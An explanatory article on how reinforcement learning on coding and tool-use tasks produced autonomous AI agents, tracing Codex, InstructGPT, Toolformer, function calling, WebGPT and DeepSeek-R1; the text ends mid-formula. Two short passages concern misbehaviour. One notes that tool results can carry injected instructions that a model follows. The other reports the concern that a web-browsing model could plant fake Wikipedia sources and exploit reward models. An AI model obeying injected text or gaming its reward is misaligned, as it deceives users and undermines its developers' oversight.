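# How reinforcement learning on coding and tool-use tasks turned assistants into autonomous agents

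## What is the difference between a tool, an assistant and an agent?

A large language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. In 2021 programmers used such models mainly to complete code. They typed the start of a function, and the model suggested the rest. Developers then built assistants, which answer requests in conversation and can call on other software, such as a search engine. By 2026 they were selling agents, which work on a software project for hours with little supervision. Developers used much the same methods to train the models throughout this period.

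Some proposals for regulating AI would allow AI tools but restrict autonomous agents. Such a rule relies on people inside AI companies being able to tell which of the two they are building. The central question is therefore when, if ever, an engineer at one of these companies could have said that agent training had begun. "Agent training" has no agreed meaning, partly because "agent" has at least three meanings, and partly because language models are trained in several stages, more than one of which might count as the start.

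### How a model learns to fix a bug

Suppose a small program has a function that computes the average of a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count. Its one fault is that it crashes on an empty list, because the count is zero. The programmer has written two unit tests, which are short automatic checks. The first checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3, and the second checks that the average of an empty list is 0. The function passes the first test and fails the second.

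Training starts with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it code, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its network's connections, to make the token that actually came next more probable. For instance, `len` should become a likely token after `return sum(numbers) /`. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". A base model may well write a correct averaging function if the preceding text makes one likely, such as a comment reading "handles empty lists". But no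 one has yet trained it to respond to a bug report, so it may continue the text with a second report.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from general web text to a mixture with more code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls almost to zero. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term's reported first use to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. The term has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and the later, narrower training, usually with an intermediate amount of data. That data can already include text formatted as instructions and answers. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning at this stage, so the stage's name does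 not reliably indicate the training method.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example outputs. Someone writes a bug report about the averaging function and pairs it with a good reply, perhaps the corrected code and a sentence of explanation. Training on thousands of such pairs turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, explains that OpenAI fine-tunes its models on text formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only one participant, "the assistant".

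Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need an example of the right answer. The model produces several replies to the bug report, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward, may come from human judgements of which reply is better or from an automatic check, in which case it is a verifiable reward. For the averaging function, the check could run both tests and give a reward of 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. A reply that returns 0 for every list gets a reward of 0 because it fails the test on 2 and 4, while a reply that first checks whether the list is empty gets 1.

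Supervised fine-tuning can use a single good example, but RL needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, as Barber and Denain explain in a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing about which approach works better. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people in the industry, several of whom wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

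In RL, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output or action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the first prompt to the final reward. If the programmer pastes the faulty function into the prompt and the model replies once, the model acts in only one turn, so the episode has a horizon of one and the task is called single-turn.

Now suppose that the programmer pastes nothing, and the fault is somewhere in a project of forty files. One reply is not enough, so the model has to produce tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that outside software reads and executes. One call lists the files, another opens the file that probably contains the fault, a third runs the tests and returns the error message, a fourth changes a line, and a fifth runs the tests again. According to the *Model Spec*, the model generates a message addressed to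 a tool, the tool's response joins the conversation as a new message, and the application runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model marks one of its messages as the end of its turn.

The program that runs this cycle is called the scaffold, or harness. The full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. A task is multi-turn if the model acts and receives a result more than once.

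To train a model on the forty-file version, developers need an environment, which is the task together with the software that responds to the model's actions and computes the reward. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer or container where a mistaken deletion does no lasting harm. Every attempt starts from the same clean state because, according to documentation from the chip maker NVIDIA, attempts must be independent for a reward to reflect the actions that earned it. Barber and Denain describe a similar environment, made up of a code repository frozen at a particular version with a failing test, an operating system and tools to work on it, and a grader that reruns the tests. They add that people in the industry disagree about where the "task" ends and the "environment" begins, and that most mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools.

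### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "tool" means different things in policy and engineering. In policy debates, an AI tool is a product that a person operates, and an agent is the opposite. Engineers call a program a tool if the model can call it, so to them an agent is something that has tools. "Assistant" is also used loosely. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that people sometimes say "agent" for more autonomous deployments, but it mostly uses "assistant" for those too.

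In RL textbooks, "agent" is a broad technical term. Sutton and Barto (2018) define it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard introduction to the field. The agent is "the learner and decision maker", and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action, then receives a reward and a new state. Sutton and Barto say in a footnote that engineers would use "controller" and "controlled system", but that they chose "agent" and "environment" because more readers would understand them. The actions can be voltages sent to a robot arm or a decision about whether to have lunch. The definition doesn't require independence, tools or a long task.

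By this standard, the single-turn bug fixer is an agent, and so is any chatbot trained on human ratings. An engineer who used "agent" in the textbook sense would date agent training to the first use of RL on a language model. That usage is consistent, but it would place the ordinary chatbot among the restricted systems. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use a narrower definition, reserving "agentic" for RL in which the model acts over many steps in a changing environment. They treat the one-reply case as a degenerate form of the same mathematics.

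In product language, whether a system is an agent depends on the loop around the model. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers by Anthropic's Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, separates workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, such as asking the model to locate a fault, asking it for a patch, running the tests and reporting the result. In an agent, the model's outputs determine which file to open next, whether to test again and when to stop. The same model can be used in either without changing its weights.

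In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) gave a similar definition after years of avoiding the word: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had earlier collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He thought the word might now have a shared meaning only among people who build such systems. He complained that OpenAI had used the name "ChatGPT agent" for a browser automation feature and "Agents SDK" for a programming library that was much closer to his own definition. A few weeks later, he added to his collection a definition from an OpenAI press pack, which describes an agent as any system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". That definition could include a workflow in which the model makes no decisions.

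Writers on governance mostly treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination. These are the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), its actions affect the world with no human in between (directness of impact), it behaves as if designed or trained for a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and its decisions depend on one another over time (long-term planning). Code completion scores low on most of these, since the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The forty-file bug fixer scores higher on all four, since its instructions may be no more than "make the tests pass", it edits the files itself, and its fifth step depends on its third.

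Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on a different set of dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The least consequential is a resettable simulation, followed by environments the system influences through people, and then the physical world. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals the system must break down, order and balance. Generality is the breadth of tasks the system can handle. They score four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with tools; and Waymo's self-driving car.

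| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework preliminary. Even so, the two middle rows give little support for a gap between assistants and agents. Claude with tools scores one level above the chatbot on three dimensions and the same on the fourth. The two schemes also differ on autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a component of agency, while Chan and colleagues prefer to keep the two separate, arguing that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency.

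Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned scales such as goal complexity into thresholds to decide which products belonged in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a public catalogue of agents. For goal complexity, a system had to reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level description of the task. For interaction with the environment, it had to be able to choose tools and have write access to a computer. A system working on the averaging function would make three calls by listing the files, opening one and running the tests, before it changed any code. The catalogue's 30 products include Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code but not GitHub Copilot, which was excluded because it handles only coding, not because it falls short on autonomy. The researchers chose these thresholds to keep the catalogue manageable and expressly declined to define agency.

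A single system can easily be an agent in one sense and not in another. OpenAI trained ChatGPT-3.5 with RL on human feedback, which makes it an agent in the textbook sense, but the plain chatbot was not an agent in the product sense because it didn't run tools in a loop. AlphaGo is one of the clearest examples of a textbook agent, yet it scores below that chatbot on three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. The reverse case matters more for deciding when agent training began. A developer can take a model trained only with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, put it in a scaffold with a file editor and a command line, and set it to work on the forty files. If it succeeds, it is an agent in the product sense even though it has never received a reward. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that RL is not the only way to build an agent.

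### Training an agent and deploying one

Training changes a model's weights, while deployment leaves them unchanged and determines which tools the model can call, what the scaffold permits and who monitors it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. It also counts use inside the developer's own company as deployment, so a system can be deployed as an agent before any customer knows about it.

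A model's training and its deployment do not always match. A company may train a model for months on multi-turn tasks in sandboxes and then offer it in a chat window without tools, or it may give tools and a loop to a model trained with neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold. On their grid, a system with substantial control over a simulated environment scores 2 for efficacy, the same as ChatGPT-3.5. A coding model working in its training sandbox, where the developers can wipe every change, could therefore score no higher than a chatbot. Its score rises when someone connects the same weights to a real company's servers.

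The equipment also does not show which activity is under way. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a score from the same checker can serve as a benchmark result or as the reward that drives training. Barber and Denain found that laboratories use environments mainly for RL, but also for benchmarking and to produce example trajectories for supervised training. The companies that build environments do not always know how their customers use them. When asked how far customers were using them to generate model solutions rather than to run RL, one founder called the question "pretty hard to answer".

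Labs also feed successful trajectories, such as a step-by-step record of an agent fixing a bug, into mid-training. There the model learns to predict the next token of these records, with no reward, sandbox or agent loop.

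## How did code completion lead to assistants that call tools?

In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a family of models that write Python code. Descendants of these models powered the code completion product GitHub Copilot. (codex-1, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a different model.) OpenAI's general language model, GPT-3, could already write simple programs from a short description, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it to write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, expected a model trained on much more code to do better.

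### Codex learns to continue code

Chen and colleagues collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Removing files that looked machine-generated or otherwise odd left 159 gigabytes. They then continued training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters (weights) on this code, using next-token prediction for 100 billion tokens. They called this fine-tuning, though it also fits today's loose definition of mid-training. To their surprise, starting from a GPT model rather than from random weights made training faster but did not improve the final result.

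Codex therefore learned to continue code rather than to help programmers. Buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code, so when a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code.

The researchers measured progress by running the programs a model wrote and checking whether they worked. The usual method compared a model's text with a reference solution, but two programs can do the same job in different words, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, a plain-English description of what the function should do. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each. One problem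 asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list, and the largest Codex model got it right on 17 per cent of attempts.

HumanEval scores use a measure called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Simply making k attempts and checking them gives a noisy estimate. The researchers instead generated a larger number of attempts, n, counted the number that passed, c, and calculated

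pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections in which every attempt fails. With five attempts of which two pass, there are ten ways to pick a pair and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and averaged the result over all the problems.

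| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | 100 attempts (pass@100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | about 0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters, some code in its training data | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The 300-million-parameter Codex beat GPT-J, which is 20 times its size, so the amount of code in the training data mattered a great deal. But even the largest Codex model struggled with descriptions that chained together simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each extra step cut its pass rate by a factor of two or three.

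Codex-S, in the last row, is the version closest to later agent training. OpenAI gathered about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites, and about 40,000 more by recording what functions in real projects received and returned while their tests ran. It ran this untrusted code in a sandbox that blocked access to the network and the host computer. To remove unclear or impossible problems, it had Codex attempt each one 100 times and dropped those where no attempt passed the tests. So in 2021 OpenAI already had coding tasks, sandboxes and an automatic check on the model's own attempts, which are the main parts of a coding environment for RL. But it used the test results only to choose which problems to keep in the training set. Codex-S learned by imitating a reference solution to each problem and received no reward for its own attempts.

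The model never received test results either. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that real programming involves trying something, seeing it fail and fixing it. They approximated this by generating many independent attempts and using an outside program to check them and select one that worked. On the easiest problems in APPS, a harder benchmark, the pass rate for one submission rose from 4.1 to 22.8 per cent when they generated 1,000 programs and chose from those that passed the three examples in the problem statement.

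### From completing code to following instructions

OpenAI's first chat assistants were developed from a later code-completion model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) traces this lineage using an index of models that OpenAI published for researchers.

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | none | next-token prediction on text |
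| text-davinci-001 | davinci | imitation of human-written answers and top-rated model answers |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3, details unpublished | next-token prediction on text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | imitation, as for text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RL from human feedback |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | optimization for chat |

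*Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same line of descent from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The code-davinci-002 model was much better at writing code than the 2021 Codex. It solved 47.0 per cent of HumanEval problems in one attempt, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

A completion model makes a poor assistant. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of the question prompts they gave davinci, the share of usable replies dropped sharply on most of their datasets. OpenAI's remedy was a three-step method it called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

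First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts that they had made up or that came from OpenAI's customers. The model then learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

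loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers get equal scores, the reward model is in effect giving each a 50 per cent chance of being the preferred one. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73 per cent. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

Finally, the researchers used RL. The model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximized was, in its basic form,

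r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability after the first step)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its supervised fine-tuned version. If RL has made an answer ten times as likely as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the term subtracts 2.3β from the answer's score. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

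The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Any two contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the preferences were somewhat noisy. The 175-billion-parameter model could also summarize code and answer questions about it, although these requests were very rare in the fine-tuning data.

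Ouyang and colleagues described their setup as a "bandit environment", after one-armed bandits, the slot machines that a player plays with a single pull of a lever. In each episode, the model received a prompt, gave one answer and got a reward, and then the episode ended. OpenAI was training an agent under Sutton and Barto's textbook definition, but the model's answers had no effect on which prompt it received next.

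The RL step also seems to have changed how the model responded more than what it could do. Ye and colleagues compared text-davinci-003, which was trained with RL, with text-davinci-002 on tests of language understanding. They found that the two performed about equally on most tests and that text-davinci-003 did slightly worse on a couple. The tests did not cover programming, so they don't show how RL affected coding ability.

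People outside OpenAI couldn't always tell which of these models had undergone RL. In 2022 a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture wrote that text-davinci-002 tended to give nearly the same answer again and again, and blamed RL from human feedback in the title. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) now opens with a correction, because OpenAI had not used RL on that model. The researcher was unsure how the assumption had become unquestioned. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a "slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. Contractors rated answers from 1 to 7, and the model learned to imitate those that scored 7. This method is similar to RL because in both, human judgement determines which of the model's own outputs become more likely. But imitation only copies the good answers, while RL also makes bad ones less likely and repeats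 the process as the model changes.

### Did training on code improve reasoning?

Because the GPT-3.5 models descended from a code model, many researchers suspected that they had learned to reason from code. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) were among the researchers outside OpenAI who tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to their sources soon after its release. The models' descent from a code model is not enough on its own to show that code was the cause, because OpenAI never explained how code-davinci-002's training differed from GPT-3's. Any improvement might have come from better text, longer training or something else.

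Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran the controlled experiment. They pretrained 64 models from scratch, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, and varied how much code the models saw and when. The main comparison had four recipes:

- text only, for 400 billion tokens
- half text and half code throughout, for 400 billion tokens
- a half-and-half model that then trained on mostly text for another 200 billion tokens
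- 200 billion tokens of code, followed by 200 billion of mostly text

The tests covered 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, two of factual knowledge and two of programming. On reasoning, the code-then-text model scored 8.8 per cent higher than the text-only model, and the half-and-half-then-text model scored 8.2 per cent higher. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would become about 54. The half-and-half-then-text model also scored about 4 per cent higher on factual knowledge. The rankings were much the same at the larger model size.

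Adding code helped reasoning only up to a point. In a separate set of runs, reasoning improved most when code made up 25 per cent of the training data, with a gain of 3.4 per cent over no code. The benefit held up to a share of about 75 per cent, but a model trained only on code did 18.3 per cent worse than one trained on none. Factual knowledge declined sooner, falling 31 per cent when three quarters of the data was code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which more code helped with arithmetic and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but could harm performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks.

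The timing and quality of the code also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues tried adding code during the "cooldown", a final stretch of pretraining on selected data that overlaps with what others call mid-training. Compared with no cooldown, a cooldown with 20 per cent code improved reasoning by 3.6 per cent and programming by 20 per cent, while one without code improved neither. When they replaced a tenth of a code-only model's data with synthetic problems whose solutions had been formally verified, its reasoning score rose by 9 per cent and its programming score by 45 per cent.

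Training on code does help with reasoning, but the measured effect is modest and falls well short of explaining the jump from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The largest model in the study was about a sixtieth the size of GPT-3. The researchers expect the findings to hold for larger models, according to the paper and VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, but they could not afford to check. The reasoning benchmarks consisted of short questions, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence, and did not require a model to carry out a plan over many steps.

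Code may have contributed more directly to tool use by teaching models the format. A tool call consists largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small language models, points out that these tokens are among the most common in source code and rare in ordinary prose. Code also provides billions of examples of correctly paired brackets and quotation marks. A model trained mostly on prose initially assigns a low probability to almost every token of a call. This plausibly explains why code models learned to use tools easily, though it only covers writing a valid call, not choosing a useful one.

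### One tool call from start to finish

When OpenAI added tool calling to its public models in June 2023, one of its examples was a question about the weather in Boston. A language model's training data doesn't include today's weather, so the model needs a weather service. The simplified exchange below uses an invented result.

1. The developer describes the tool in text: `{"name": "get_current_weather", "parameters": {"location": "string", "unit": "celsius or fahrenheit"}}`. This description goes into the model's prompt along with the user's question, "What's the weather like in Boston?" The model has no other knowledge of the tool.
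2. The model generates `{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}`. It produces this one token at a time, exactly as it would produce a sentence. Nothing has happened yet in the outside world.
3. The developer's program recognizes the output as a call, reads the name and the arguments, and contacts the weather service. The program could equally refuse, or ask the user for permission first.
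4. The service replies, and the program adds the reply to the conversation as text: `{"temperature": 54, "conditions": "rain"}`.
5. The program runs the model again on the whole conversation so far. The likeliest continuation is now an answer such as "It's 54 degrees and raining in Boston."

Microsoft, which offered the same models to its customers, stressed the third step, in which the customer has to execute the call that the model generates. The same division of labour applies to more powerful tools. If the developer replaces the weather service with a program that runs unit tests, the program returns an error message in step 4, which the model can use to correct the averaging function.

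Returning results as text also creates a weakness. The model processes a tool's reply like any other text, so it can follow instructions contained in a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) mentioned a working demonstration of this attack and advised developers to use trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase.

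### How models learned to make the calls

A model can sometimes produce tool calls just from examples in its prompt. By 2023 there were also at least two ways to train this skill into a model's weights, and neither required rewarding the model for completing a task.

*Toolformer*, by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (February 2023), showed that a model could generate its own training data for tool use. The team, mainly at Meta, started with GPT-J, the open model that Chen and colleagues had compared with Codex, and gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They wrote a handful of examples for each tool, prompted the model to insert calls into ordinary web text wherever they might be useful, and then executed the calls.

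Most of the proposed calls were useless, so the researchers needed a filter. Their idea was to keep a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict. Take the sentence "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers". If the model first sees a call that asks for the length of the Nile and returns "6,853 km", the next few words become much more probable. Formally, they kept a call when

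L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the next few tokens when it has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the error with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller, and τ is a threshold. The Nile call scored 2.08. In another text, "85 patients (23%) were hospitalised alive", the model had proposed dividing 85 by 23, which is meaningless, and that call scored −0.02. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the texts with the surviving calls written into them, using ordinary next-token prediction. When the trained model produces the symbol that announces a result, the software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the answer and lets it continue.

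The effect on arithmetic was large. GPT-J's score on ASDiv, a set of word problems, rose from 7.5 to 40.4 per cent, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0. Search helped less. Toolformer beat models of its own size on three sets of factual questions but stayed behind GPT-3, partly because it couldn't rephrase a query that had returned nothing useful.

Toolformer was a long way from an agent because its training data did not teach it to chain calls. The model had proposed each call separately, so the data contained no example in which the result of one call fed into another. It therefore could not answer a question that required checking today's date and then looking something up. During testing, the researchers allowed only one call per question so that the model would not keep calling tools without ever answering. They also had the software start a call whenever the opening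 symbol was among the ten most likely next tokens. This raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 8.5 per cent with normal text generation to 100 per cent in one test set, so its tool use depended in large part on a setting outside the model.

OpenAI's version, which it called function calling, followed on 13 June 2023 in updated releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had fine-tuned the models to detect when a function needs to be called and to reply in the right format, but it did not disclose what data it had used or whether any RL was involved. Training the models to imitate correct calls would have been enough. OpenAI's later developer guide, *Fine tuning with function-calling*, shows how to improve the skill by having a strong model write requests paired with the correct calls and then fine-tuning on them. This doesn't establish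 how the company trained its own models in 2023.

Function calling made tool calls reliable enough to chain, though an engineer who worked on it at OpenAI might reasonably have described the work as teaching a chatbot to fill in forms correctly. Willison (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the model continues after it receives a result. A developer who repeats this process until the job is done has built an agent in the product sense, by prompting alone.

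### WebGPT: reinforcement learning on a browser in 2021

OpenAI trained a model with RL to carry out long sequences of actions almost a year before it released ChatGPT, so work on agents did not simply follow work on completion, instructions and tools. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described training GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. It cited work from 2017 and 2018 that had used RL to control web browsers for other tasks.

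The researchers built a text-only browser. At each step, the model reads a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and some other information, and replies with one command. It can search with Bing, click on a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage to use as a reference. Software carries out the command and produces a new summary. The model starts each step afresh, so it remembers only what the summary contains. When it issues a stop command or reaches the action limit, it writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted. The model is running tools in a loop towards a goal, and the setup fits the narrow definition of agentic RL that Zhang, Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025.

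GPT-3 could not operate the browser at first because it could not produce commands in the right format. It learned the format from about 6,000 demonstrations in which people used a graphical version of the browser to answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model learned to imitate their commands through behavior cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories.

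They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them, much as Ouyang and colleagues did a few months later for InstructGPT. They tried using the reward model for RL with PPO and for best-of-n sampling. In each RL episode, the model browsed for at most a randomly chosen number of actions between 20 and 100, wrote its answer and then received the reward model's score, with a penalty for diverging from the imitation model. Best-of-n required no further training. The model answered the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and they kept the answer that scored highest on the reward model.

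Best-of-n clearly outperformed RL. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time. They preferred the RL-trained model's answer to that single answer 58 per cent of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. The researchers suggested that best-of-n did better partly because making 64 attempts uses far more computing power and lets the system visit many more websites, then judge which ones were useful. They also suggested that RL tends to exploit errors in the reward model and reduces the variety of the model's outputs, which makes further attempts less valuable. Much of RL's early advantage over plain imitation disappeared once they tuned the imitation model properly.

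They therefore left RL out of their main evaluations. The best WebGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, used imitation and best-of-64. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. Imitation alone would not normally beat the people being imitated, so the human comparisons made a real difference, though they were used only to select among finished answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75 per cent of the model's answers were true, better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

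The training procedure is hard to classify. The researchers used RL on a multi-step task, but after each browsing episode they inserted 15 more in which the model only wrote an answer from the references it had already gathered. The model therefore did no browsing in 15 of every 16 episodes. The researchers added the writing episodes because writing accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The change roughly doubled the efficiency of training, but the team's best system used no RL.

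Nakano and colleagues considered the risks of letting a model act on the live web during training. They wrote that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that RL would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links. For more capable models, they argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch early any model exploiting its access.

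## What changes when reinforcement learning moves from one answer to many steps?

In the years around WebGPT, RL on language models mostly optimized single answers to single prompts, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers first replaced human judgements with automatic checks as the source of reward, and lengthened the episodes later. When they did, the rule for updating the weights stayed almost the same, and most of the differences were in the data that went into it.

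### Single answers with an automatic check

In 2021 OpenAI used test results only to choose training problems for Codex-S. Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce (2022) used test results as a reward in *CodeRL*. They had a model write a program for a problem and ran it against the problem's unit tests. The program earned +1 if it passed them all, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile.

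The benefit of RL was small. The researchers tested a 770-million-parameter model on APPS, the harder benchmark on which OpenAI had also tried Codex. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 2.00 per cent of the problems in one attempt. Further training that combined imitation with RL raised this to 2.20 per cent, while RL alone lowered it to 1.64 per cent.

RL had a much larger effect on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out its reasoning at length in a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale RL taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising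 as OpenAI used more computing power for RL.

OpenAI did not disclose how it calculated the reward or what happened during an episode. The announcement describes reasoning followed by an answer and mentions no tools, which suggests single-turn training but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. That model produced many candidate programs for each problem, and a separate selection procedure chose 50 to submit.

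The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more detail about its own reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers applied RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Software scored the answers by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with known solutions or running programs against test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right markers. The researchers avoided trained reward models for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale RL.

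The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the AIME. Its answers became much longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began to write "wait" more often while rechecking its work. By the end of training, an answer could run to 65,536 tokens. This was still single-turn training, because the model received nothing from outside while it wrote, and the check ran only after it had finished.

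To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek's researchers started again from the same base model and alternated imitation with RL. R1 still could not use a search engine or a calculator. They wrote that an RL environment for tool use was "not hard to build" and expected the next version to handle such tools. They had also done little RL on software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that it slowed training.

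### How a reward changes the weights

All of this training aims to increase J, the average reward of the model's answers. A test suite returns only a score, with no indication of how the weights should change to improve it. The policy gradient solves this problem by estimating the right direction from a sample of attempts:

∇J = E[(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

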